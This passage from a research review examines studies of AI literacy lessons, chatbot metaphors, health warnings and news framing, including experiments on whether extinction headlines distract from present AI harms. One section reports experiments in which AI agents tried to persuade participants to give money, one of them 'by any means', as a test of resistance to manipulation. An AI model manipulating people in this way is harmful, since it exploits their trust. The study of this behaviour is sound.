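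A teacher who repeated the lesson with such a model would risk teaching the opposite of what the researchers intended, because children who expect AI to know everything would watch it get every puzzle right. If the teacher used GPT-4o without explaining that it is old, the children would learn about a limit that newer models no longer have.

The game could still teach children that AI changes. It already lets them switch between several OpenAI models, so they could give the same puzzle to an old model and a new one and see that "AI can't do this" is only true of a certain system at a certain time. They can also enter random patterns, and if a model invents a rule for one, they can recognise the error however good the model is at real puzzles.

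### A French workshop that changed what pupils did

Knowing that AI can be wrong helps pupils little if they still accept whatever it produces. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) observed how pupils aged 13 to 15 used a chatbot after a two-hour workshop, and compared them with pupils at the same French school who hadn't attended.

The workshop covered how large language models generate text and why a fluent answer can be incomplete or wrong. In small groups, pupils then received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it and improved it. None of these exercises used the science problems from the later test.

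Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 others each solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Every problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. Half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, but the researchers didn't tell the pupils this.

| Outcome | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used an incomplete prompt as suggested | 51.5% | 66.7% |
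| Used a complete prompt as suggested | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The increase in follow-up questions is the clearest result (d = 0.80). Pupils from the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct. The workshop had a larger effect for incomplete prompts than for complete ones, but this difference could be due to chance (p = .228), so some pupils may have become warier of every suggested prompt without getting better at spotting the bad ones.

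The better habits had only a modest effect on the pupils' final answers. The two groups' scores differed by about one point out of 20 (d ≈ 0.3), and both groups got little more than half the points, even with a chatbot's help.

The workshop pupils also answered a questionnaire before and after the workshop on topics such as their trust in ChatGPT, its usefulness and its fairness. No single part of it changed reliably once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The small shift in general attitude was favourable, at 0.11 points on a four-point scale. Pupils therefore became more careful with a chatbot without turning against it. Their questionnaire answers were unrelated to their final scores (r = .01).

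If Clerc and colleagues had used only the questionnaire, they would have concluded that the workshop did almost nothing. In the Australian workshop, pupils' self-ratings rose sharply, but nobody observed what they did. Although the two workshops differed in many ways, they show that pupils' behaviour can change without a change in their self-ratings, and that a change in self-ratings doesn't prove that behaviour changed.

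The French comparison is stronger than a before-and-after study but weaker than a randomised experiment. School timetables determined which classes attended the workshop, and the researchers had no measure of how good the pupils already were at science. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were weaker or less motivated than their classmates, their absence raised the workshop group's average.

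Not every short lesson has this effect. Clerc and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru titled "Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations". The French pupils had practised checking and revising, which may have mattered more than the explanation of how language models work. Their study could not test this because it had no group that received only the explanation.

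### Why gains after a lesson can mislead

People's ratings of their own AI literacy can rise even if they don't take the lesson that researchers are testing. In *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), the average rating rose from 3.56 to 3.77 among people who used an interactive simulation about language models. But ratings on the same topic also rose significantly in one of the two control conditions, where people didn't use the simulation.

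Studies of university courses often have no control group. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) reports that students felt more confident after the course, especially about the skills it had taught most intensively. The paper notes that general exposure to AI during the semester could explain part of the gain. Regression to the mean could also explain part of it, because people with unusually low first scores tend to score closer to average the next time, with or without a course.

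They are less cautious about the skills on which confidence didn't rise significantly, such as reading research in general. They suggest that these skills improved too, but that the class was too small to show it. That may be right, but if a non-significant gain is always explained by the size of the class, no result could count against the course.

Objective tests avoid the problem of self-ratings, but a test can follow a lesson so closely that it measures little beyond that lesson's content. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) tested adults in a robotics training programme with a general AI literacy test and short quizzes after each unit. The trainees improved significantly on the quizzes but not on either of two versions of the general test. They may have learned the material without being able to apply it more widely, or the general test may have covered things the course never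 taught. The groups were also small, with thirteen trainees in the first, so the study could have missed a moderate gain on the general test.

*Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* criticises such overlap between lessons and tests, and researchers' reliance on tests they wrote themselves. The paper is about studies that use AI to teach other subjects, but researchers who evaluate lessons about AI often write their own tests too.

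These studies also tested pupils too soon to show whether any changes last. The Australian pupils answered on the day of their workshop, the French pupils answered two days after theirs, and the puzzle study had no later test. A corrected misconception is especially likely to return if everyday experience supports it. A chatbot that answers factual questions instantly looks as if it is consulting a database, and pupils will see that far more often than they will hear a teacher explain otherwise.

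The pupils in these studies also aren't typical. The children who played the puzzle game belonged to a group that regularly designs technology with adult researchers, so they were used to criticising it aloud. Two of the three Australian schools were girls' schools. Schools that agree to host AI workshops probably have teachers who are interested in the subject, and the same lesson may have less effect when the teacher is less interested.

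Finally, studies of lessons that don't work are less likely to be published. Suppose researchers compare two classes of 30 pupils and the lesson's true effect is d = 0.2. In a study of that size, the difference has to reach about d = 0.5 to be statistically significant. If journals published only significant gains, every published study of this kind would report an effect at least two and a half times the true one, and averaging them in a meta-analysis would not correct the error.

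*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* found severe publication bias in research on using AI to learn other subjects, based on 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses. Nobody has shown that the bias is equally severe in research on lessons about AI. The Korean meta-analysis may suffer less from it, because it included many master's theses, which students have to submit whatever they find. The 2026 meta-analysis found no significant difference between types of publication, but that comparison can't include studies that nobody published. The true average effect of school AI lessons is therefore probably smaller than 0.89, by an unknown amount.

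## What explanations, metaphors and warnings change in randomised experiments

Short messages about AI can change what people think it is and how much they trust it, but they have seldom helped people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assigned people to different messages.

Lowering people's trust in AI doesn't necessarily improve their judgement. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) argue in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that teachers should aim for "calibrated trust", which matches what a system can do. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) applies a similar standard to behaviour, under which people rely on AI appropriately if they follow its good advice and reject its bad advice.

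To check this, a researcher needs to know how much right advice people accept and how much wrong advice they reject. People who simply become warier reject more of both kinds. People's judgement has improved only if they reject more wrong advice without a similar increase in the right advice they reject.

### Chatbots as machines, tools or companions

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2026) tested whether a metaphor changes what kind of mind people think an LLM has. In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues assigned 470 American adults who knew little about AI to watch one of three videos or none. The videos lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator and structure. Each included a section on how LLMs learn from huge amounts of text, but the rest of the content differed.

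| Video | Main content | What the narrator finally calls LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | How an LLM gives each possible next word a probability and picks a likely one | "computer programs" |
| Tools | What LLMs are useful for and how to write a clear request | "tools" |
| Companions | How LLMs show empathy, so that talking to one is like talking to a close friend | "social and intelligent beings" |

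Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, to what extent LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired. Chen and colleagues sorted the capacities into three groups based on which ratings tended to be correlated. The table shows the average ratings.

| Kind of capacity | Companion video | The other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as knowing things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
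| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers weren't just repeating what they had heard. But the emotional ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale. Although the narrator had told viewers that an LLM was like a friend who "truly cares about you", on average they still didn't believe that LLMs have feelings or intentions.

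The machine video didn't lower the ratings compared with no video. This is little encouragement for teachers who hope that explaining word prediction will correct human-like ideas of AI. The emotional ratings had almost no room to fall, but the cognitive ones did. It is also unclear how low an accurate viewer's ratings should have been, since people can reasonably disagree about whether an LLM "knows" things.

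People who watched any of the videos were more confident in their ratings than people who watched none (4.95 against 4.47 out of 7), even though the videos conflicted with each other. A short lesson can therefore make people more confident without moving them towards one correct view.

Human-like descriptions didn't increase trust. People who watched the companion video trusted the output of LLMs less than people who watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77), and the other two groups were in between. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), by contrast, people who compared AI to a friend, teacher or assistant tended to trust it more. But that study recorded metaphors people chose themselves, and people who already trust AI may be more likely to call it a friend. The metaphors also explained only an additional 3 per cent of the variation in trust after accounting for people's background and use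 of AI. Chen and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of a message's effect, although its videos differed in more than the metaphor. The tool video showed LLMs producing useful results, which is a reason to trust their output.

The machine video also made people feel more positive about LLMs (4.98, compared with 4.48 for those who saw no video). Tully and colleagues had warned that explaining AI might make it less appealing by making it seem less magical. In this experiment, an explanation had the opposite effect, at least in the few minutes after the video.

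### From beliefs to accepted answers

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the videos to 604 new participants, none of whom used LLMs more than about twice a week. The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities. Participants also answered eight factual questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Each question came with an answer and explanation from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and a contradiction appeared in half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones.

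The videos made no reliable difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta, which was between 74 and 77 per cent of the time in all four groups. People's overall reliance on the LLM's answers therefore barely changed, even when a video changed what they believed about an LLM's mind.

The machine video did make viewers less likely to accept contradictory answers. They agreed with Theta on 57 per cent of these, compared with 62 per cent for participants as a whole, and accepted consistent answers about as often as everyone else. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of LLMs as machines may help people stay vigilant.

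This kind of vigilance could hardly improve anyone's score in the experiment. Theta contradicted itself as often when it was right as when it was wrong, so rejecting every contradictory answer would have meant rejecting as many right answers as wrong ones. In everyday use, a contradiction is more likely to be a sign of error, so the same habit could be useful. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves.

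The participants were bad at spotting Theta's errors, agreeing with 80 per cent of its wrong answers and 71 per cent of its right ones. Chen and colleagues had chosen questions that few people could answer, and they suspect that the wrong answers often matched what people already believed. If so, some of this agreement wasn't reliance on Theta. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes a way to avoid this problem by asking people for their own answers first and then counting how often they switch to the AI's.

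Working with Theta also weakened the effect of the companion video. Among people who had watched it, those who answered the questions with Theta before rating LLMs' cognitive capacities gave them 5.41, while those who did the rating first gave them 5.83. Only a quarter of Theta's answers were both right and free of contradictions, so it gave people little reason to think LLMs are intelligent. A more accurate system might have strengthened the video's effect.

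### Warnings about health answers

Many chatbots display a line such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared this disclaimer with more detailed warnings in an experiment with 500 American adults. They assigned 116 people to see only the disclaimer, below sample chats about health. The other 384 first read a set of cards that each named a risk, explained it briefly and gave an example of a bad reply. In one, a user asks how to prepare for starting a family with a partner, and the AI assumes the partner is a husband.

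The cards came in four versions, covering either the general risks of LLMs or risks specific to health, with or without extra cards on how LLMs work. The extra cards explained, for instance, that an LLM generates text by probability and that its claims are hard to trace to a source. All participants then read the same five chats, on subjects from arthritis to loneliness, and rated how much they trusted AI with health information and how confident they were in deciding when to use it.

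| Comparison | Trust (d) | Confidence in deciding (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk cards rather than the disclaimer alone | −0.45 | −0.14 |
| Health risks rather than general risks | −0.26 | +0.06 |
| Mechanism cards rather than none | −0.21 | −0.06 |

The risk cards lowered trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards about health risks lowered it more than general ones did. Differences in people's confidence in deciding when to use AI were small enough to be due to chance, although Zhou and colleagues had expected the cards to increase that confidence.

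The explanation of how LLMs work added little. It may have lowered trust slightly, but the main test was not quite significant at the usual threshold (p = .071), while a second test was (p = .046). It had no measurable effect on confidence. This counts against the idea that people will know when to rely on a chatbot once they know how it works. A person can understand that an LLM chooses words by probability and still not know whether its advice about a blood test is more reliable than its advice about diet.

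Lower trust was an improvement only if people had trusted AI too much. The experiment provides only indirect evidence of this, because nobody had to judge whether an answer was right. Before showing the cards, Zhou and colleagues gave participants two test questions about generative AI, one of which required picking the best description of an LLM. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those with the lowest scores trusted AI most and were most confident about when to use it. The cards moved low scorers closer to high scorers on both measures.

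The published averages and coefficients allow rough estimates for different groups, assuming the effect changes by the same amount with each right answer. On that assumption, the cards lowered trust by about 0.7 points among people who got both questions wrong and by about 0.1 among people who got both right. Average confidence stayed flat, but it fell by an estimated 0.6 points or slightly less among people who got both wrong and rose by nearly 0.3 among people who got both right.

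The result for confidence (p = .001) is more reliable than the one for trust (p = .033), because Zhou and colleagues ran ten tests of this kind and only the confidence result would pass a standard correction for that number. They conclude that people need some knowledge of AI to turn a warning into a decision. But the fall in confidence among the least informed may have been a good thing, because they had been the most confident and had the least reason to be. The study also measured only how confident people felt, not whether their decisions were sensible.

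The cards reduced people's preference for AI relative to an ordinary web search for medical questions (d = −0.29) and for help in living with a condition (d = −0.30). For emotional companionship, people preferred AI to a search engine with or without the cards. They may reasonably have been more cautious about medical uses, where wrong facts are more dangerous, or they may simply have found web pages a poor source of companionship.

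Participants' written comments help explain why the warnings didn't make decisions easier. Many wrote that people should check important information, but few mentioned what they would check or how. Some misread the cards. One took an example about privacy to mean that AI could "pull a real person's medical records". Others doubted the mechanism cards because their own chatbot sometimes gave its sources, which is a fair objection if the chatbot searches the web. The people who use AI products most can lose trust in a warning that doesn't match what those products currently do.

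### Playing the part of a model in training

*Train Yourself as an LLM* tests LLMimic, a tutorial that gives a much fuller account of how LLMs work. Players take the role of an LLM for about 15 minutes. They choose likely next words, imitate sample answers, and then pick the better of two replies, three tasks that correspond to the main stages of training. A score on the screen rises or falls with their choices. Some of the examples are about persuasion, including how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details.

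In December 2025, researchers assigned 141 American adults to the tutorial and 133 to an 11-minute video about the history of AI. Afterwards, both groups rated their own AI literacy on ten statements, for a total between 10 and 70. The tutorial group averaged 55.22, with a standard deviation of 6.26, and the video group averaged 51.44, with a standard deviation of 6.76. Dividing the difference by the combined spread of the two groups gives the effect size:

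d = (55.22 − 51.44) / √[(140 × 6.26² + 132 × 6.76²) / 272] = 3.78 / 6.51 = 0.58

This is a medium effect by convention, but it was measured with self-ratings, which are only weakly related to test scores. The largest gain was on a statement about being able to explain how developers train AI, which the tutorial had just covered. People also rated themselves higher at choosing tools to program an AI, although in the exercises they only picked words and replies. Their ratings for noticing and preventing AI's influence on their decisions didn't reliably change.

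Trust in AI fell in the tutorial group, but the comparison group shows that the tutorial did not cause the fall. A before-and-after study without a comparison group would probably have attributed the fall to the tutorial.

| Trust in AI's responses (1 to 7) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | 5.13 | 4.70 | −0.43 |
| History video | 4.91 | 4.54 | −0.37 |

The tutorial accounts for at most 0.06 of the 0.43 points, and even that difference could easily be chance. The researchers think trust may have fallen in both groups because the tutorial and the video both discussed AI's limits. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because the second time people had to judge "based on my experience in this study so far", and most of that experience was a lesson.

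Each participant then interacted with one of three AI agents that tried to influence them. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children. Another tried to get money by any means, for no particular cause. The third helped people book a hotel and promoted certain hotels as "featured". The table shows the percentage of participants the agents persuaded.

| Agent | Tutorial | History video |
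|---|---|---|
| Charity | 69.2 | 75.9 |
| Money for no cause | 26.2 | 32.4 |
| Hotel | 44.7 | 60.0 |
| All three | 48.2 | 59.4 |

After adjustment for people's background, the tutorial lowered the odds of persuasion by 42 per cent (p = .045). Odds are the number of people who were persuaded divided by the number who weren't, so they fell by more than the share of people persuaded, which dropped by 11 percentage points, or about a fifth.

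Some of that gap arose by chance, because more people from the tutorial group met the agent that requested money for no cause, which persuaded few people in either group. If both groups had met the three agents equally often, the gap would have been about 9 points. An analysis that took the agents into account still found lower odds of persuasion in the tutorial group, but its confidence interval ran from 66 per cent lower to 1 per cent lower. The tutorial probably made people harder to persuade, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

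Whether people became more discerning is even less certain. The share who gave to charity fell by about 7 percentage points and the share who paid the agent without a cause fell by about 6, so the drop was similar for legitimate and suspicious requests. The researchers point to the amounts as a sign of discernment, because among people who paid, the tutorial group gave more to the charity (72 dollars against 63) and less to the other agent (43 against 61). But only 11 people in each group paid the other agent, and the people who chose to pay may have differed between the groups in other ways. Participants also knew they wouldn't lose any real money.

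Neither self-rated AI literacy nor trust explained why the tutorial group was harder to persuade. People may have learned something that the ratings did not measure. The tutorial's examples of persuasion may also explain the result, because the history video was not designed to match them. To find out whether understanding how an LLM learns makes people harder to persuade, researchers would need to compare the tutorial with a version without those examples.

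### Warier, or better at judging answers?

A small experiment with Estonian pupils shows what can happen when people become only warier. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 pupils in their last year of school eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong. Beforehand, 19 randomly assigned pupils had read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it wisely, while the other 17 had read only a short introduction. The table shows how the pupils dealt with ChatGPT's answers, in per cent.

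| | Full text | Short introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 63.2 | 80.9 |
| Rejected wrong answers | 51.3 | 44.1 |
| Average of the two | 57.2 | 62.5 |

The full text made pupils reject many more right answers (p = .025). They also rejected slightly more wrong ones, but that difference could easily be chance. Across both kinds of answer, the pupils who had learned more about ChatGPT made somewhat worse decisions, yet they rated themselves higher on knowing how it works and how to use it wisely.

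How much wariness costs depends on how often the AI is right. The pupils who read the full text accepted 17.7 percentage points fewer right answers and 7.2 points fewer wrong ones. If *a* is the share of ChatGPT's answers that are right, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the text improves decisions only when

7.2 × (1 − *a*) > 17.7 × *a*

which means that *a* must be below 0.29. Pupils would therefore have gained from this extra caution only if ChatGPT had been wrong at least 71 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that pupils would have accepted and rejected answers at the same rates whatever ChatGPT's accuracy, and a wrong answer about medicine can do far more harm than an ignored right one. Still, as AI systems become more accurate, general distrust costs people more good answers for every bad one it helps them avoid.

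These figures are imprecise because the experiment had only 36 pupils. Puppart and Aru also left out five pupils who had spent less than 30 seconds on the full text, which may have made that group more careful than the other. The experiment can't rule out that such a text usefully reduces how often pupils accept wrong answers. Researchers also need to count how often pupils reject right answers, because a study that counted only accepted wrong answers would have found a small change in the desired direction.

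*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people used an LLM to help them solve logic questions and estimate numbers from pictures. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words for which the model's confidence was low, and advice that only hinted at the answer. Each made people less likely to accept wrong advice in at least some versions of the tasks, but they generally did not make people better overall at judging when to rely on the LLM. Some people also became more confident after a bad decision.

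Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau asked people to classify images of geometric shapes with help from an AI whose advice got worse during the experiment. According to *Study published: Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from their German research centre, TRR 318, telling people to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

Some earlier experiments had more encouraging results. Puppart and Aru cite one by Chiang and Yin, in which people accepted wrong advice less often after reading a short warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. In another, by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text on AI literacy reduced both kinds of mistake. Both experiments used simulated AI systems rather than LLMs. Chiang and Yin's warning also told people when the AI was likely to fail, which is more useful than saying only that it sometimes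 does.

People can also make more correct decisions without getting better at telling good AI advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on different ways of displaying AI advice, the AI was right in 75 per cent of cases. People who saw one display followed 67.8 per cent of its right advice and rejected 43.8 per cent of its wrong advice. With another display, they followed 77.4 per cent of the right advice and rejected 35.4 per cent of the wrong advice. These rates imply that the share of correct decisions rose from about 62 to 67 per cent, but only because people followed the AI more often and it was usually right. With an AI that was usually wrong, the same change would have led to fewer correct decisions.

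### Help with a particular answer

Most of the messages in these experiments are about AI in general, but users have to decide whether to accept each answer. Information attached to the answer has done better. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that when an LLM explained its answers, people accepted more of them, whether they were right or wrong. When it gave sources, people judged the answers better, accepting more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones. But sources only help if people read them, and many of the regular chatbot users CNTI interviewed rarely opened the links.

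Practice may also help. The French pupils in Clerc and colleagues' study practised with a chatbot and became better at judging its answers, while the Estonian pupils in Puppart and Aru's study only read a text. The comparison is weak because the tasks and the pupils' ages also differed, and only Puppart and Aru assigned pupils at random. Haritz and colleagues recommend long, hands-on courses in which pupils explain why a model behaves as it does, but these short experiments can't show whether such courses would work.

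A message can also teach people which questions to ask a chatbot. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested two short lessons, an animation and a set of images, with 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and hadn't been to university. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to ask ChatGPT about various health situations.

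For higher-risk situations, the average was 3.12 without a lesson, 2.69 with the images and 2.42 with the animation. For lower-risk situations, the lessons made no significant difference (p = .800). People became more careful where a mistake would matter most, rather than turning against ChatGPT in general. A lower average trust score can't show this distinction. But participants only stated their intentions, and someone worried about a symptom at night may act differently. Reluctance to ask ChatGPT can also be the wrong choice for someone who would otherwise ask nobody.

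## How news framing and talk of catastrophe change opinion in experiments

Reading one article or a few headlines about AI's effects on society usually moves people's opinions slightly toward the message. Headlines about human extinction make people think AI is more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they haven't reliably made people less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. These experiments measure how much opinions change rather than whether they improve, because most opinions about AI's future can't be scored as right or wrong.

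### How a framing experiment works

In a framing experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read texts that emphasize different aspects of the same subject, then ask everyone the same questions. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle, 2026) reports one such experiment about factory robots that work beside people. The 1,151 participants resembled the German working population in age and gender. Each read one of six short mock newspaper articles, three positive and three negative, about jobs, workers' autonomy or accidents.

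The positive article on accidents reported that robots take over dangerous tasks and that severe injuries could fall by 30 per cent. The negative one reported that people often have to work close to the robots and that severe injuries could rise by 30 per cent. Because the articles make opposite claims, a reader who expects more danger after the negative one may have believed its claim rather than reacted to its emphasis. A purer test of framing would give both groups the same fact in different words, such as "40 of 50 patients survive" and "10 of 50 patients die".

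Brauner and colleagues first checked whether readers had noticed the frame by asking them to rate the article on eight pairs of opposite words. Readers clearly had noticed it, and their ratings differed most on whether the article was negative or positive and frightening or reassuring. Participants then rated such robots in general. The table shows their average ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, with effect sizes calculated from the published averages and spreads.

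| Rating of the robots | Negative article | Positive article | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 55.8 | 61.4 | 0.31 |
| Benefits | 62.8 | 64.8 | 0.11 |
| Overall value | 56.8 | 60.0 | 0.16 |

The answers to the individual questions show that higher safety scores meant people felt safer. The paper labels these scores "perceived risks", which wrongly suggests that the positive articles made robots seem riskier.

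The frame strongly affected people's opinions of the article but only slightly affected their opinions of the robots. On average, even readers of a negative article rated the robots above the middle of the scale. Because everyone read an article, the experiment can't show whether the positive articles raised opinions of the robots, the negative ones lowered them, or both.

### Did the frame change how people weigh risks and benefits?

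Brauner and colleagues also examined how people combined safety and benefits into a judgement of the robots' overall value. They conclude that after a negative article, risk can become a "dealbreaker" that large benefits don't make up for. Their figures imply the opposite. With every rating on a scale from 0 to 1, the equations that best fit the answers are:

After a negative article: value = −0.09 + 0.69 × safety + 0.63 × benefits − 0.32 × safety × benefits

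After a positive article: value = −0.01 + 0.52 × safety + 0.45 × benefits + 0.01 × safety × benefits

The paper calls the first variable risk and gives it a minus sign. But entering the negative group's average risk with a minus sign gives a value below zero, which is outside the scale. Entering the group's average safety with a plus sign gives about 0.57, which matches its actual average.

The last term means that, after a negative article, benefits mattered more to people who felt unsafe. A 10-point rise in expected benefits went with a 5.3-point rise in overall value among people who rated safety at 30 out of 100, but only a 3.7-point rise among those who rated it at 80. After a positive article, the rise was about 4.5 points for both groups. The difference between the two frames is only moderately reliable (p = .023), so it supports no firm conclusion about how bad news changes people's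 reasoning. It also does not support advice to communicators that assumes fear cancels out benefits.

Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, also found modest effects in two German experiments. In one, 862 people read about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. Readers trusted AI more when the article stressed progress than when it stressed uncertainty, harm and accountability.

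In the other experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages, then talked to a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. The article's framing affected their view of the chatbot only indirectly. People who had read about progress felt less fear, and people with less fear judged the chatbot more favourably. The evidence for the second link is weaker, because the researchers randomly assigned the articles but not how afraid people felt.

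Both experiments probably include some careless answers, which tend to make a real effect look smaller. Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions. That rule would have removed about three-quarters of the participants, so they raised the limit to five blocks before analysing the data.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

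Some critics argue that warnings about AI destroying humanity draw attention away from the harm AI already does, and that this benefits the companies causing it. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* raised the worry about distraction before ChatGPT's release. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and Hanna and Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*. *Big bang, low bar* disputes the editorial's advice.

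A more recent version comes from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette companies that, in the 1950s, responded to evidence that smoking was harmful by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies avoid regulation by filling the debate with possible future dangers.

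Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of the argument about individual worry. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, all from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

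Three groups of participants saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were all about AI's threats to humanity, another's were about its present harms, and the third's were about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed these ratings. An asterisk marks changes that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and a dash means the study has no published result for that rating.

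| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, their ratings of those harms would have fallen. Only the rating of impact in May fell, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction (p = .051). In June the same rating rose slightly. The published p-value for June implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely in the June experiment.

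The May and June results for impact differ by more than chance would usually produce, possibly because each May participant rated one present harm, chosen at random, while everyone in June rated all of them. Also, half of the May participants were British. The experiments are strong evidence against a large, general distraction effect, but they don't rule out that extinction headlines make some present harms seem slightly less serious.

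The question about impact may also be too coarse to separate serious risks. In June, participants rated the impact of existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, about the same as that of present harms, although extinction would be far worse than biased software. Many people may give anything serious a high score. Participants did rate present harms as clearly more likely than existential risks, whichever headlines they had seen.

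Stories about possible futures can help people think of more kinds of harm. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), some people read invented stories about AI in healthcare, others read and discussed them, and a comparison group did neither. In the comparison group, 79 per cent of the harms people named were damage to health, loss of services or loss of privacy. The researchers measured the variety of harms using entropy, which was 2.3 in the comparison group, 2.9 among people who only read the stories and 3.7 among those who also discussed them. These values are equivalent to about 5, 8 and 13 equally common kinds of harm. The stories were about medical care, so the result may not apply to stories about machines taking over.

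### What defenders of the distraction argument can still say

A person can worry about two things at once, but parliaments have limited time and research funders have limited budgets. Ministers could neglect biased welfare software because they are preparing for a catastrophe, even if no voter has become less concerned about bias. This possibility is consistent with Hoes's conclusion, in a University of Zurich statement, that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

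*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also concludes that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

The political version of the argument needs its own evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps, including one version in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. The paper points out that ChatGPT's success may have caused both the investment and the warnings. Even if the warnings attracted investment, more money for AI needn't mean less attention to its harms. The paper accepts that executives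 who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms, but this doesn't show that extinction warnings gave them that influence. Researchers could count hearings, grants and laws about present harms before and after the warnings spread in 2023, though other events in those years would make the cause hard to isolate.

Some people who take extinction risk seriously draw a stronger conclusion from the experiments. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concern about one AI risk tends to increase concern about others. The February result supports this, because extinction headlines also raised ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms. The increase in June was smaller and could be due to chance. The commentary also objects that Hoes called extinction risk "sci-fi doom" when announcing the study, but notes that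 any bias this reveals would have worked against the study's result.

### Support for developing or restricting AI

Changing how risky AI seems doesn't necessarily change what people want governments to do about it. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), an early experiment on policy, tested one-sentence messages in March 2020. All 1,936 participants, who were American adults, read a definition of AI. One group also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, another read that it "could spell the end of humanity", a third read both sentences, and a control group read neither. Participants then answered three questions about developing AI, funding research on it with public money and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI.

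| Sentence | Average support |
|---|---|
| Progress | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Danger | 2.41 |

Only the difference between the progress and danger groups was statistically significant, and it was small (d = 0.17). Neither sentence reliably changed opinion compared with no sentence.

The researchers also showed some participants pictures of voice assistants, household robots or film villains such as the Terminator. The pictures made no reliable difference on their own but seemed to strengthen the effect of a sentence with a matching message. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the voice assistants and read about progress, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the film villains and read about danger. These were the most extreme of 16 groups, so chance probably widened the gap between them.

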